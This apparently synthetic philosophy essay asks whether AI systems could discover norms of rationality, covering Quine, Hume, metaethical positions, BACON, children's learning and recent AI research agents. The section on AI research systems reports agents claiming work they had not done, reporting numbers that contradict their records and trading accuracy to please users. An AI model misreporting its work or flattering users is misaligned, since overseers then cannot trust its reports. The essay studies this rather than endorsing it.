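# Whether AI systems could discover normative truths about rationality

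## The question, and what would count as discovering a norm

A normative truth about rationality is a truth about how people ought to reason, believe or decide, rather than how they actually do. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could discover such truths, partly because they disagree about whether any exist.

Someone who sees a fair coin land heads five times in a row and concludes that tails is now the better bet commits the gambler's fallacy. The earlier tosses have no effect on the next one, so the chance of tails is still one half. Suppose an AI system studies betting records and reports that most people reason this way, and also that they ought not to. Betting records are the right kind of evidence for the first claim, but it is much harder to say what would be evidence for the second. Records of the tosses might show that tails follows five heads about half the time, but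 that is a fact about coins. A conclusion about how people ought to think also requires the premise that their expectations ought to match the chances, which no number of tosses can establish.

### Norms of belief and norms of decision

An empirical claim describes how things are, and observation can count for or against it. A normative claim rates something as better or worse, or prescribes a way of thinking or acting. Norms of rationality include epistemic norms, which are for forming, holding or revising beliefs, and norms of decision, which are for choosing between actions given one's beliefs and aims.

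Bayesianism supplies the best-known epistemic norm. Write P(H) for one's confidence in a hypothesis H and P(H|E) for one's confidence in H on the supposition that some evidence E is true. Then P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). The equation is a theorem of probability theory, and people who reject Bayesianism accept it too. The norm is that on learning E, and nothing else, one ought to make P(H|E) one's new confidence in H. A familiar norm of decision has the same build. One can multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and add up the results, and that is arithmetic; the norm is that one ought to choose the act with the highest total. (Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum, a dispute that Newcomb's problem brings out.)

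Norms also differ in whom they bind. A hypothetical norm applies to people who have a particular aim (if you want A, do B), while a categorical norm is meant to apply whatever one's aims are. Science yields hypothetical norms, as Wrenn (2006) points out in *Epistemology as Engineering?*. For example, anyone who accepts Newton's mechanics has to rate a rocket with enough fuel to reach escape velocity as better for getting into space than one without it. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whom Wrenn quotes, thought that the study of how to form beliefs was "a branch of engineering" in this sense, and he included detecting the gambler's fallacy among its tasks. Once the aim is named, which for Quine was truth or successful prediction, what achieves it is a factual question.

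On Quine's view, the machine can justify condemning the gambler's fallacy just by showing that people who commit it predict coin tosses worse than they think they do. But Wrenn gives two examples to show that this leaves out whether a goal is worth having. Those who want to get the most out of their dinner should eat with friends, and those who want to get the most out of their heroin should take it with friends. Both norms may be true, and the same sort of inquiry would establish both. Many people would still say that only the norm about dinner gives them any reason to act, because getting the most out of one's heroin is not a goal worth having. Engineering can show that a goal is useful for some further goal, but it seems poorly suited to showing that a goal is worth having in itself.

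### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. The essay *‘Is’ and ‘Ought’ and Rationality* extends his complaint to reasoning, on the ground that a rational belief is, roughly, one we ought to hold. It works through increasingly complex cases. Science can describe a rock's mass and composition, but nothing follows about what the rock ought to do. The same is true of a virus, a bacterium and a horseshoe crab, whose behaviour is more intricate but still only behaviour. If all that science adds in the human case is more intricacy, why should humans be different?

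The obvious reply is that if Ann wants to eat an apple then, other things being equal, she ought to eat one, and her wanting it is a natural fact about her. The author answers that if wanting an apple were simply being in a certain brain state, then anyone in that brain state ought to eat an apple. He finds this incredible, so he denies that wants are brain states.

That is a lot to give up, and the argument for giving it up is weak. One commenter objected that "you cannot derive an ought from an is" often means no more than "I don't know how to". Another pointed out that physicists identified temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules, even though the match with the older idea of heat was imperfect. Perhaps wants will be identified with something physical in the same way. Even so, a science of wants would establish only hypothetical norms, which depend on wants, and not categorical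 ones. Hypothetical norms also face some of the same difficulty. A man who wants A and agrees that B is the only way to get it, but does nothing about it, has made no mistake about the facts. Criticising him requires the further norm that people ought to take the means to their ends.

### What there might be for a machine to find

Philosophers worked out the main positions on normative facts with morality in mind, but the positions carry over to reasoning with little change.

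Normative realists hold that some normative claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Naturalists among them hold that normative facts are natural facts, which can be studied empirically. For a naturalist, good reasoning might just be reasoning that reliably leads to the truth. If so, a machine could discover which reasoning is good the same way it discovers other empirical facts.

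Non-naturalists are realists who think that normative facts exist over and above whatever the sciences describe. On this view, there is something for a machine to find. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) imagine a realist's machine as a "moral microscope" that would reveal what people cannot make out unaided. Its answers would be hard to check, because people could only compare them with their own considered principles and judgements, which they had hoped to improve on.

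Constructivists accept that there are normative facts but hold that they depend on us, for instance on what we would judge after reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this kind of dependence with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people believe but is worth a thousand dollars only because of what people think it is worth. A machine could discover constructed norms by studying people. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, argues that such truths would be easier for an AI to discover, since we can verify what people would care about in various circumstances. That seems doubtful if the circumstances include ideal reflection, which nobody has ever carried out.

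Non-cognitivists deny that normative judgements describe facts. On their view, someone who says that one ought not to expect tails is expressing an attitude or a plan. A machine could still learn people's attitudes and predict their verdicts, which Frank and Klincewicz compare to a model forecasting the weather, but it would have no further fact to discover. Non-cognitivists have long struggled to explain how an expression of attitude can be part of an argument. "If one ought not to expect tails, one ought not to bet on tails" looks like a claim about what follows from what, but only things that can be true or false seem able to follow from one another.

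Error theorists agree with realists that people who make normative judgements are trying to say something true, but they think no such judgement is true. If they are right, a machine could not discover norms, because there would be none to discover. One can be an error theorist about morality alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its treatment of knowledge, also describes an error theory on which there are no facts about good and bad belief.

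None of these positions determines which norms someone should follow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is at least plausible at first sight that someone could judge beliefs by the reliability of the methods behind them and still be a non-cognitivist, an error theorist or a relativist about the status of such judgements. So people might agree entirely about what a machine had reported and still disagree about whether it had discovered a normative truth.

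### Garfinkel on realism about rationality

Many people doubt that there are moral facts but take facts about rationality for granted. Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, thinks this combination is hard to defend, because nearly all the usual objections to moral realism apply just as well to normative realism in general. Some of these objections concern what moral facts could be. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, for example, asked how demands on our conduct could be part of the fabric of the universe. Others concern how we could know moral facts, since it is unclear why our intuitions should be any guide. Both kinds of objection apply to "one ought to proportion one's confidence to the evidence" as much as to "one ought to keep one's promises". Physics doesn't describe demands on belief any more than it describes demands on conduct, and we would still be relying on intuition to judge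 what good reasoning is.

Garfinkel was criticizing the rationalist community, a loose network of people, many of them writing online, who try to improve their reasoning. Members often call themselves anti-realists, yet they treat Bayesian updating as correct and argue at length about which decision theory is right. This struck him as rather like an atheist following debates about which god is the true one. Garfinkel does not quite call himself a realist, since he finds realism suspicious on both counts. But he thinks giving it up would leave little to say about anything, and adds that if there are no facts about what we should believe, then it cannot be a fact that we should believe there are none.

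A commenter on the essay replied that "people should update by Bayes's rule" is shorthand for saying that the rule produces the most accurate beliefs, with a hint that accurate beliefs are in the listener's interest. This amounts to naturalism, which Garfinkel had already challenged with an argument from Derek Parfit. A dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain can choose a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The chance of pleasure exactly offsets the torture in expected value, and the lollipop makes the total slightly positive. One decision theorist says he should accept, while another, who gives weight to risk, says he should refuse because he will almost certainly suffer for nothing. If "should" meant "has the higher expected value", the first would be stating a tautology and the second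 would be contradicting arithmetic, but neither seems to be doing so.

The example is a good argument against any simple translation of "should" in matters of decision. It is a weaker argument against the shorthand reading of the gambler's fallacy, where everyone can assume that the aim is to be right about the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who thinks all reasons for action depend on the agent's ends is not obviously committed to thinking the same of reasons for belief. Garfinkel's point about the shared objections still holds, but norms of belief and norms of decision might still fare differently.

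### An argument that a machine could do it

The case for thinking that a machine could discover how one ought to reason comes down to four steps.

1. Machines can discover empirical facts.
2. They do so by reasoning in ways that are in fact good.
3. One can investigate which ways of reasoning are good as one investigates other matters.
4. So a machine could discover which ways of reasoning are good.

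This is a reconstruction of a line of thought that its supporters mostly leave unstated, and it should not be attributed to any one philosopher. Bentham's Bulldog comes close to it when he suggests that whatever makes a system highly intelligent might also make it competent at philosophy by default. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He also acknowledges that the idea could fail, because careful reflection might only make a system's beliefs more coherent without correcting its mistaken starting points.

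Few would now dispute that machines can discover empirical facts. The claim that they do so by good reasoning seems equally uncontroversial, if "good" means something like "reliable". The dispute is over step 3, where the meaning of "good" can shift. If good reasoning is reasoning that tends to produce true beliefs, one can investigate it, and the conclusion is that a machine could discover which methods are reliable. The conclusion is far more interesting if good reasoning is reasoning that one ought to use, but then it no longer follows from the machine's ability to find facts.

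Quine's appeal to engineering is the natural defence of step 3. Wrenn distinguishes seven versions of the objection that a scientific theory of knowledge cannot be normative in the required way. The appeal to engineering answers the four least sophisticated, including the charge that such a theory can have no normative consequences at all. By itself, it does not answer the complaints that science yields no categorical norms and that science cannot establish that the goals it serves are worth having. Hookway, in *Naturalism and Rationality*, grants that empirical information settles questions about means and ends, but calls it very controversial to suggest that questions about how to form beliefs are typically of this kind.

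A defender of step 3 does not have to rely on experiment alone. Another commenter on *‘Is’ and ‘Ought’ and Rationality* compared the study of rationality to number theory, in which mathematicians capture some of their intuitions about numbers in axioms and then derive the rest. Machines can derive results from axioms, but derivation does not settle which axioms to accept, and the commenter conceded that people disagree much more about the right axioms for rationality than about those for number theory.

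Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, raises a different worry about step 3. Empirical truths support one another. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a system missing one of these truths could infer it from the other. A language model might in principle use such connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. Queloz thinks a machine would have fewer such connections to use for truths about value, because values conflict and need not form a coherent whole. His argument is most persuasive for hard choices between values. The worry seems smaller for norms of belief, because the laws of probability are about as tightly connected as any truths are.

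### Three questions for any supposed discovery

Because so much depends on what "good" means, any claim that a machine or anything else has discovered a norm raises three questions. What was found? Who supplied the standard for judging whether a way of reasoning does well or badly? Could anyone use the finding to learn how to reason?

Suppose a machine compares thousands of strategies for predicting coin tosses and ranks the gambler's fallacy near the bottom. It has found that people who reason this way are overconfident about the next toss. The people who built the machine chose accuracy as the standard.

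Standards of this kind are easy to overlook. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, find no agreed definition of a rational agent in AI, and observe that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by measures other than the ones they were trained on. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that the standard AI researchers set for their machines rests on a description of how people reason. If they are right, a machine might meet the standard perfectly by learning how people reason, without learning whether they should reason that way.

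A gambler who wants to predict the coin could learn from the ranking how to reason. But one who plays for the thrill of feeling that tails is due may accept every figure in the ranking and still ask why he should change how he reasons. Clarke-Doane argues in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* that even the normative facts would not settle practical questions like his.

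## Programs that find scientific laws

If a machine had to know how it ought to reason in order to discover facts, then every machine that has discovered a fact would already know some normative truths. BACON, a program from the 1970s, is a good test of this idea because it reasoned by a few rules, which its programmers published.

### How BACON recovered Kepler's third law

Pat Langley wrote the first version of the program BACON and developed it further with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, his co-authors on *Scientific Discovery* (1987). BACON takes a table of measurements and looks for a combination of the columns that has the same value in every row. It recovered Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of the time it takes to orbit.

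Three rules are enough for this:

1. If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
2. If one quantity rises as another falls, calculate their product.
3. If a quantity has the same value in every row, report that as a law.

Here are the rules applied to modern figures for five planets. D is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is its orbital period in years.

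| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

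BACON's programmers did not give it the law, but they did give it a good deal of guidance about how to reason. The third rule, for example, needs a margin for how much spread to tolerate. To three decimal places, the last column runs from 0.998 for Mercury to 1.001 for Jupiter. Only some of that spread comes from rounding. Newton's theory implies that Jupiter's figure should be about 0.1 per cent higher than the Earth's, because Jupiter is heavy enough to make a difference. The program therefore has to tolerate some spread to find Kepler's law, but if it tolerated a lot, it would report laws that do not exist. How much disagreement one ought to accept between a law and the data is a normative question, and the programmers answered it when they set the margin.

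The programmers also decided what went into the table. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, make this criticism of STAHLp, a related program that rediscovers the role of oxygen. STAHLp starts from two statements. One says that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. The other says that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a gas. Together they imply that calx of mercury is partly made of itself, and the simplest fix is to add oxygen to the first statement. But eighteenth-century chemists had many more observations than these two, and most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could combine chemically with other substances at all. Lavoisier had to change that assumption, whereas the programmers built the change in from the start.

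### Simon's means and ends

Karl Popper held that there is a logic of testing scientific ideas but no logic of having them. Simon disagreed in "Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?" (1973). He thought that there were norms of discovery, which specify the features a process should have if it is to reach a given goal efficiently.

BACON's rules are easy to defend in this way. Another program might try every combination of D and P with whole-number powers from −3 to 3. There are 48 of these, excluding the one where both powers are zero, but BACON reaches the law on its third attempt. Anyone who wants to find laws like Kepler's quickly therefore has a reason to use BACON's rules. A machine could run this comparison itself, so it could discover norms of Simon's kind. These norms are hypothetical, like those Quine assigned to engineering.

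Simon's account is narrower than it might seem, however, because he treated discovery as finding a pattern in existing data and set aside whether the pattern would continue. Eighteenth-century astronomers knew of another pattern in the planets' distances, the Titius–Bode law, in which the gaps between orbits roughly double with each step outwards. It predicted a planet at 19.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and in 1781 William Herschel found Uranus at 19.2. It put the next planet at 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. Kepler's law holds for both planets. Before Neptune's discovery, astronomers had to judge how far to trust each pattern. They had good reason to trust Kepler's more, because Newton had explained it, but BACON could not take such a reason into account.

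Battleday and Gershman add that Simon described a logic of problem solving rather than of discovery, because someone has to decide which phenomena need explaining and what a good explanation would look like before the search can begin. This is consistent with Simon's claim about means and ends, but it means that the part he automated leaves out much of what scientists need to know about how to reason.

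### What AI research systems do now

Most of today's AI research systems are language models that run experiments by writing code or operating laboratory equipment. They acquire their habits of reasoning from text and further training, and nobody writes out rules of inference for them, so we have to observe what they do to find out which norms they follow.

Some of these programs make discoveries that hold up in the laboratory. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a report on a Chinese technology site, describes a month-long project in the autumn of 2026 that combined Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, a platform built by the company Molecule.one. Given only loose guidance, the system proposed a way to join two common chemical structures by removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, and it planned 384 experiments. Nearly all of them failed. Human chemists found that two starting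 materials used in almost every experiment reacted badly with each other. After the system replaced the problematic ingredient, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded. The initial failure came from a gap in chemical knowledge, and the humans had missed the problem too.

Other failures look more like bad judgement about evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

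One of the questions was how to detect when a model is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's automated reviewer made almost the same criticism, pointing out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing better existed. But the agent generally responded to such reviews by adding caveats rather than rethinking its approach. This evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, though stronger models have appeared since.

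It is hard to tell from a bad paper whether its author misjudged the evidence or lacked the skill to analyse it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found a way to separate the two. They took 18 biology questions that an agent could answer from a supplied dataset, and made versions of each dataset with the evidence for the right answer either removed or reversed to favour a different answer. Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also answered 83% correctly with no data. In only 41% of cases, an agent gave the right answer, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

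Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in the ten gene tasks with meaningless labels, so the agents could no longer rely on what they remembered about those genes. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, while accuracy on the original data barely changed. So the agents could interpret the data, but their memory of the genes had often outweighed it. On four synthetic genetics problems, where there was little to remember, the agents struggled mostly with technique. Their answers changed with the data but were too imprecise to pass.

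Sticking with the remembered answer may not have been a mistake. Someone who is nearly certain of a fact about cells, and then sees one dataset that contradicts it, may be right to suspect the dataset. By Bayes's rule, they should suspect it if their prior is strong enough. Zhang and Li acknowledge this, but reply that most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, which does look like a fault. Still, the 41% figure only measures how often agents follow the data in front of them. Zhang and Li's choice of test assumes that agents should always do so, which is a separate question.

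Agents also break rules that nobody disputes. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and gave them rules in advance, such as that every number had to be traceable to a record of the experiment. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 of its 15 papers and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 11, although GPT-6 Astra also graded the submissions.

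### Does an "is" require an "ought"?

BACON's programmers supplied its norms, so one might say that its discovery did rest on their normative knowledge. Jessica Taylor argues more boldly in her essay "Is Requires Ought" (2019) that any reasoner with a rich enough set of justifications for its factual claims must accept some claims about what ought to be.

Suppose Ann says there is a plate on the table because she can see it, and she believes that her visual cortex produces what she sees. If she came to think that her visual cortex wasn't giving her accurate information, she ought to reconsider whether the plate is there. So on Taylor's view, Ann's claim about the plate depends on her accepting norms about how her senses ought to work and how she ought to respond if they don't. These norms only limit what she can reasonably believe, and need not govern what she does with the plate.

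A commenter replied that people believed in plates two hundred years ago, when they knew nothing about the visual cortex. He added that one could easily build a competent system that did not represent its own consistency, let alone believe that it ought to be consistent. BACON is more or less such a system. It follows the rule that a constant quantity indicates a law, but it has no belief that one ought to reason that way.

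Taylor answers that systems like this do not make justified claims. She compares them to someone who makes claims about numbers but could not be persuaded that 1 + 1 = 2, and so isn't really doing mathematics. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language models in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They examined more than 25,000 runs of somewhat older models and found that in 68% of the records, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered. They conclude that the way such agents reach their results cannot justify those results.

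The commenter reasonably suspected that this made Taylor right by definition. If only a reasoner who accepts norms can make a justified claim, then justified claims require norms, but machines can still discover facts without making justified claims in that sense. D³/P² is the same for every planet in the table whether or not BACON has any beliefs, and the people who read its output can check the figures. The chemists didn't need to know whether Gemini had good reasons for its proposal, because they could test the reaction.

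Another difficulty is that "ought" can shift its meaning here, as "good" can. If "Ann's eyes work as they ought" just means that they are reliable, Taylor's argument yields only hypothetical norms for anyone who wants accurate beliefs.

### Why some rules must be followed without being believed

Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) is a reason to think that no reasoner could believe all of its rules before using them. Achilles shows the Tortoise an argument from Euclid:

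- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he should accept Z. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise then asks why he should accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles needs another premise each time, so the argument never ends.

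On the usual view, a rule of inference cannot function as just another premise, and at some point one has to draw the conclusion from the premises. The same is true of programs. If BACON's programmers had typed "a constant quantity indicates a law" into its table of data, nothing would have happened, because the program would have needed another rule for using that sentence. They had to build the rule into the program's procedure.

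Taylor claims only that a reasoner accepts some norms, which is compatible with Carroll's story. The story does show that no reasoner, human or machine, could first believe every norm it follows. But a reasoner can examine any one of its rules while relying on others, just as a programmer can test BACON's third rule with a second program.

So a machine can use a good rule without knowing that it is good. An AI system can also state a good rule but fail to follow it. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the automated reviewer objected to arguing from a few examples, and the agent continued to argue that way. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly distinguishes a trained scientist's habit of asking what the evidence would look like if a hypothesis were wrong from a model's ability to write about that question when asked.

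Knowing that a rule is right seems to take more than either of these. A scientist who knew that BACON's margin of error was right could presumably explain why it wasn't ten times larger, and would change it for noisier instruments. BACON could do neither. A language model can often give the textbook explanation, but it learned that explanation from people who had already worked it out, so its answer is a poor example of discovery.

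### Could optimisation rule out norms altogether?

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms. Sarma directs the argument at language models trained with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that score highly.

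According to Sarma, a system governed by norms must satisfy two conditions. It must refuse to cross some boundaries, whatever it would gain by crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, and the mechanism that stops it cannot itself rely on reasoning. Otherwise, a system whose reasoning had gone wrong would have to use that same reasoning to notice the fault. A second reasoning process could check the first, but it would need a third to check it. Sarma says optimisation violates both conditions. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can earn 101, an optimising system will give up accuracy, and it cannot stop itself because it always produces whatever scores highest.

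The first half of this argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. If pleasing the user could never earn more than 50 points, the system would never knowingly give up accuracy worth 100, although it might accept a small risk of doing so. Sarma would call that a heavily weighted preference, not a real boundary. Sarma also dismisses systems that rank one value strictly above another, arguing that at some point they stop pursuing the first and turn to the second. But under a strict ranking, no amount of the second value makes up for any loss of the first, which is what it means for a boundary to be closed to trade-offs.

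A more serious problem concerns the difference between how a system came about and how it works. Sarma considers the objection that natural selection is also a kind of optimisation, so humans could not respond to norms either. Sarma replies that selection shaped human minds but does not determine each of their steps, since people carry out the adaptations it produced without calculating their fitness. But much the same is true of a trained language model. The training score shaped the model's internal settings, and the model ordinarily answers questions using those settings without calculating the score. Sarma says that its outputs still derive from maximising reward, but human behaviour derives from selection in a similar sense.

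The evidence doesn't fit the claim of impossibility very well either. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence for an answer, the agent said in 35% of the Claude runs that the data could not settle the question, but in most of those runs it gave the old answer anyway. Sarma predicts this kind of failure. But when Zhang and Li added "the provided data are insufficient" to the list of answers, the agents gave the old answer less than half as often and were no less accurate on the intact data. Sarma could reply that these agents only imitated stopping, because stopping now scored better. But Sarma also holds that observation can show that a machine lacks a genuine alarm, though never that it has one. In that case, no behaviour could be evidence that a machine has one, and the argument has to depend on the theoretical claims alone.

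Even if Sarma were right, a machine might discover norms that it could not respond to. Similarly, a gambler may know that he ought not to expect tails after five heads and still be unable to stop expecting it.

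## How children come to reason well

BACON's programmers wrote its rules, but nobody does this for a child. Although newborns have no views about how to reason, many adults can explain what is wrong with the gambler's fallacy. If children discover some norms of reasoning as they grow up, a machine might be able to do so too. Psychologists disagree about whether children work out these norms for themselves, are born following them, or learn them from other people.

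### Piaget and the pebbles

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children construct logic for themselves. He liked to tell a story about a friend, later a mathematician, who as a small boy counted a row of pebbles and got ten. The boy counted from the other end and got ten again, and when he put the pebbles in a circle there were still ten. He had learned that the order cannot affect the total. Piaget thought the boy learned this from his own counting and arranging, not from the pebbles, which had no order until he arranged them.

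*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) gives Piaget's example of a young child who thinks a row of coins contains more coins once someone spreads it out. Piaget found that children usually stop making this mistake at around seven. He thought they learned to carry out actions in their heads and reverse them, so they could imagine pushing the coins back together. Older children may add that the number *has* to be the same, and see no need to count again. A child who understands that can also see that anyone who gives a different number has made a mistake, which is close to accepting a norm.

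If Piaget was right, ordinary children do something much like discovering a norm, though he was less clear about how they do it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that children cannot acquire a more powerful way of thinking by learning new concepts, because learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, and a child must be able to frame a hypothesis before testing it. Luo and colleagues say that neither Piaget nor Fodor explained how children's thinking becomes more powerful.

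Piaget also underestimated babies. Xu (2019), in *Towards a Rational Constructivist Theory of Cognitive Development*, describes an experiment in which four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen that hid a solid shelf. When the screen came away, they looked longer if the ball was under the shelf than if it was on top. But when other researchers asked two-and-a-half-year-olds to find the ball in a similar set-up, they searched below the shelf half the time. Even these much older children apparently couldn't act on what the babies knew. Neither result much weakens Piaget's claim about logical necessity, since a baby can expect a ball to stop without thinking that it had to.

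### Children as scientists

Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff defend a different account, known as the theory theory, in *Words, Thoughts, and Theories* (1997). They think babies are born with theories about objects and people, and replace these theories as evidence comes in. For example, babies under a year old tend to look for a vanished object where they last saw it, even after this has failed several times, but they grow out of the habit. In their view, the mental mechanisms for replacing theories are also inborn, but stay largely the same for life. Gopnik thinks scientists use the same mechanisms, so she describes them as big children.

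*Android Epistemology for Babies* (Glymour, 2000) explains what is distinctive about the theory theory with an imaginary "Einstein machine", borrowed from the philosopher Kevin Kelly. After its first hundred data points, the machine prints E = mc. After the next hundred it prints E = mc³, and from then on it prints E = mc². It gets the right answer in our world, but it would print the same thing in a world where the equation was different. Glymour says that many psychologists think children likewise go through a fixed series of beliefs triggered by normal experience. On the theory theory, by contrast, a girl who grew up on a space station without gravity would develop a different and correct theory of how things move.

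The theory theory suggests that children who grew up in a very different world would not learn different norms of reasoning, even if their world called for them. On this view, children learn about objects, but the devices they learn with hardly change, so a child could become a much better physicist without learning anything about how to do physics. Glymour thinks a decisive test between the two views of childhood would require raising children in a physical environment very unlike the Earth's. Even that would not help with logic, because a valid argument cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion in any environment.

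Xu's theory, rational constructivism, borrows from both sides. She thinks babies start with representations that are richer than sensations but are not yet the kind of concepts that words express. They build these into theories by learning language, by updating their beliefs roughly as Bayes's rule requires, and by what she calls constructive thinking, which includes analogy, explanation and thought experiments. For example, a child who believes that a grain of rice weighs nothing because she cannot feel its weight can work out, without putting it on a scale, that it must weigh something.

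The child with the rice already follows rational principles and uses them to improve her concept of weight. Although the example resembles Piaget's boy with his pebbles, Xu does not think the child's logic itself develops in stages. Xu's account therefore explains more about how children construct theories than about how they could construct the principles.

It is also not obvious that the principles are always good. Xu cites experiments in which adults who tried to explain data were more likely to notice a broad pattern in it than adults who only described it. When there was no broad pattern, trying to explain the data made people learn less. So people who habitually look for explanations still have to learn when to stop.

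### The magnet experiment

Bonawitz, Ullman and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Evidence?*, tested how well young children revise their theories. They showed 78 four- and five-year-olds a yellow block and a blue block at opposite ends of a stand, along with six identical red blocks that had supposedly lost their yellow and blue covers. The blocks contained magnets. An experimenter touched each red block to the yellow block and the blue block, and each time the red block stuck to one and pushed the other away. The children had to say whether each red block was really yellow or blue, and then predict what would happen if two yellow blocks, two blue blocks, or a yellow and a blue block were brought together.

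Since each of the three predictions can be "stick" or "push", there are eight possible theories. Two of them fit everything the children had seen. Under one, blocks of the same colour push each other away, as the like poles of real magnets do, and under the other they stick together. A child who picks the wrong theory can still make it fit by swapping the colours of all the red blocks, so she has to work out the colours and the theory together.

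Of the 75 children who finished, 35 predicted that objects of the same kind would stick together, and 15 predicted that they would push each other away. Guessing would have produced about nine of each. Another 20 children answered the questions without seeing any evidence, and their answers did not differ reliably from guesses.

For 47 of the children, the experimenter then brought together two of the blocks they had sorted, and this one collision was enough to show which theory was right. In one group, the blocks behaved like real magnets, and the number of children with the theory that fitted all the evidence rose from 6 to 13 out of 28. In the other group, the experimenter secretly forced the blocks to do the opposite, and the number rose from 9 to 15 out of 19. Each child saw only one kind of collision, but to have the right theory she also had to predict the other two kinds correctly.

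Bonawitz and colleagues compared the children with a Bayesian model, which gives each theory a prior probability, then raises or lowers it depending on how well the theory predicts what the blocks do. In an earlier version of the paper, they allowed a one-in-five chance that any observation was misleading. The theory that all the blocks stick together is wrong about one collision for each of the six red blocks, so its odds relative to a theory that is right about all of them fall by a factor of (0.8 / 0.2)⁶, or 4,096. The two surviving theories are right about every collision before the final one, so until then only the prior distinguishes them. The final collision favours one of them by 0.8 / 0.2, or four to one.

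The model matched the children's answers best when its prior favoured the theory that like blocks stick together. A rough calculation shows why this prior matters. Suppose a reasoner starts with the children's own odds of 35 to 15 in favour of that theory. Suppose also that what she sees is four times as likely under the theory it fits as under the other. If she sees two like blocks push apart, the odds become 60 to 35 for the other theory, a probability of about 63%. If she sees them stick, her confidence that like sticks to like rises to about 90%. The children were also much more likely to settle on the theory that fitted the evidence when that theory matched their initial preference.

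The evidence for improvement within each group is fairly weak. Bonawitz and colleagues report p-values of .045 and .046, but these come from one-tailed tests, and two-tailed p-values would have been above the usual .05 threshold. The evidence for a difference between the two groups' final answers is much stronger (p < .0001).

The experiment shows that children can update their beliefs well, but not that they learn they ought to. Nobody asked the children whether they had been right to change their minds, or whether a child who ignored the last collision would have been making a mistake. Bonawitz and colleagues chose the decisive test, and they point out that the children did not need to know how to design one. They also doubt that children carry out all the Bayesian calculations, even unconsciously. The children who saw the faked collisions came to believe something false about magnets,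 but they reasoned no worse than the others.

### When children begin to criticise reasoning

In "From Inference to Reasoning" (2004), the psychologist David Moshman distinguishes inference from reasoning. People make an inference, usually automatically, whenever they go beyond the information they have. They reason, in his sense, when they deliberately try to hold their thinking to standards they take to be correct. By this definition, the children in the magnet experiment may have made excellent inferences without reasoning.

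Children show some awareness of their own thinking very early. Xu mentions a study in which 20-month-olds who were unsure where an object was hidden asked for help finding it. But noticing that you don't know something is different from noticing that an argument is bad.

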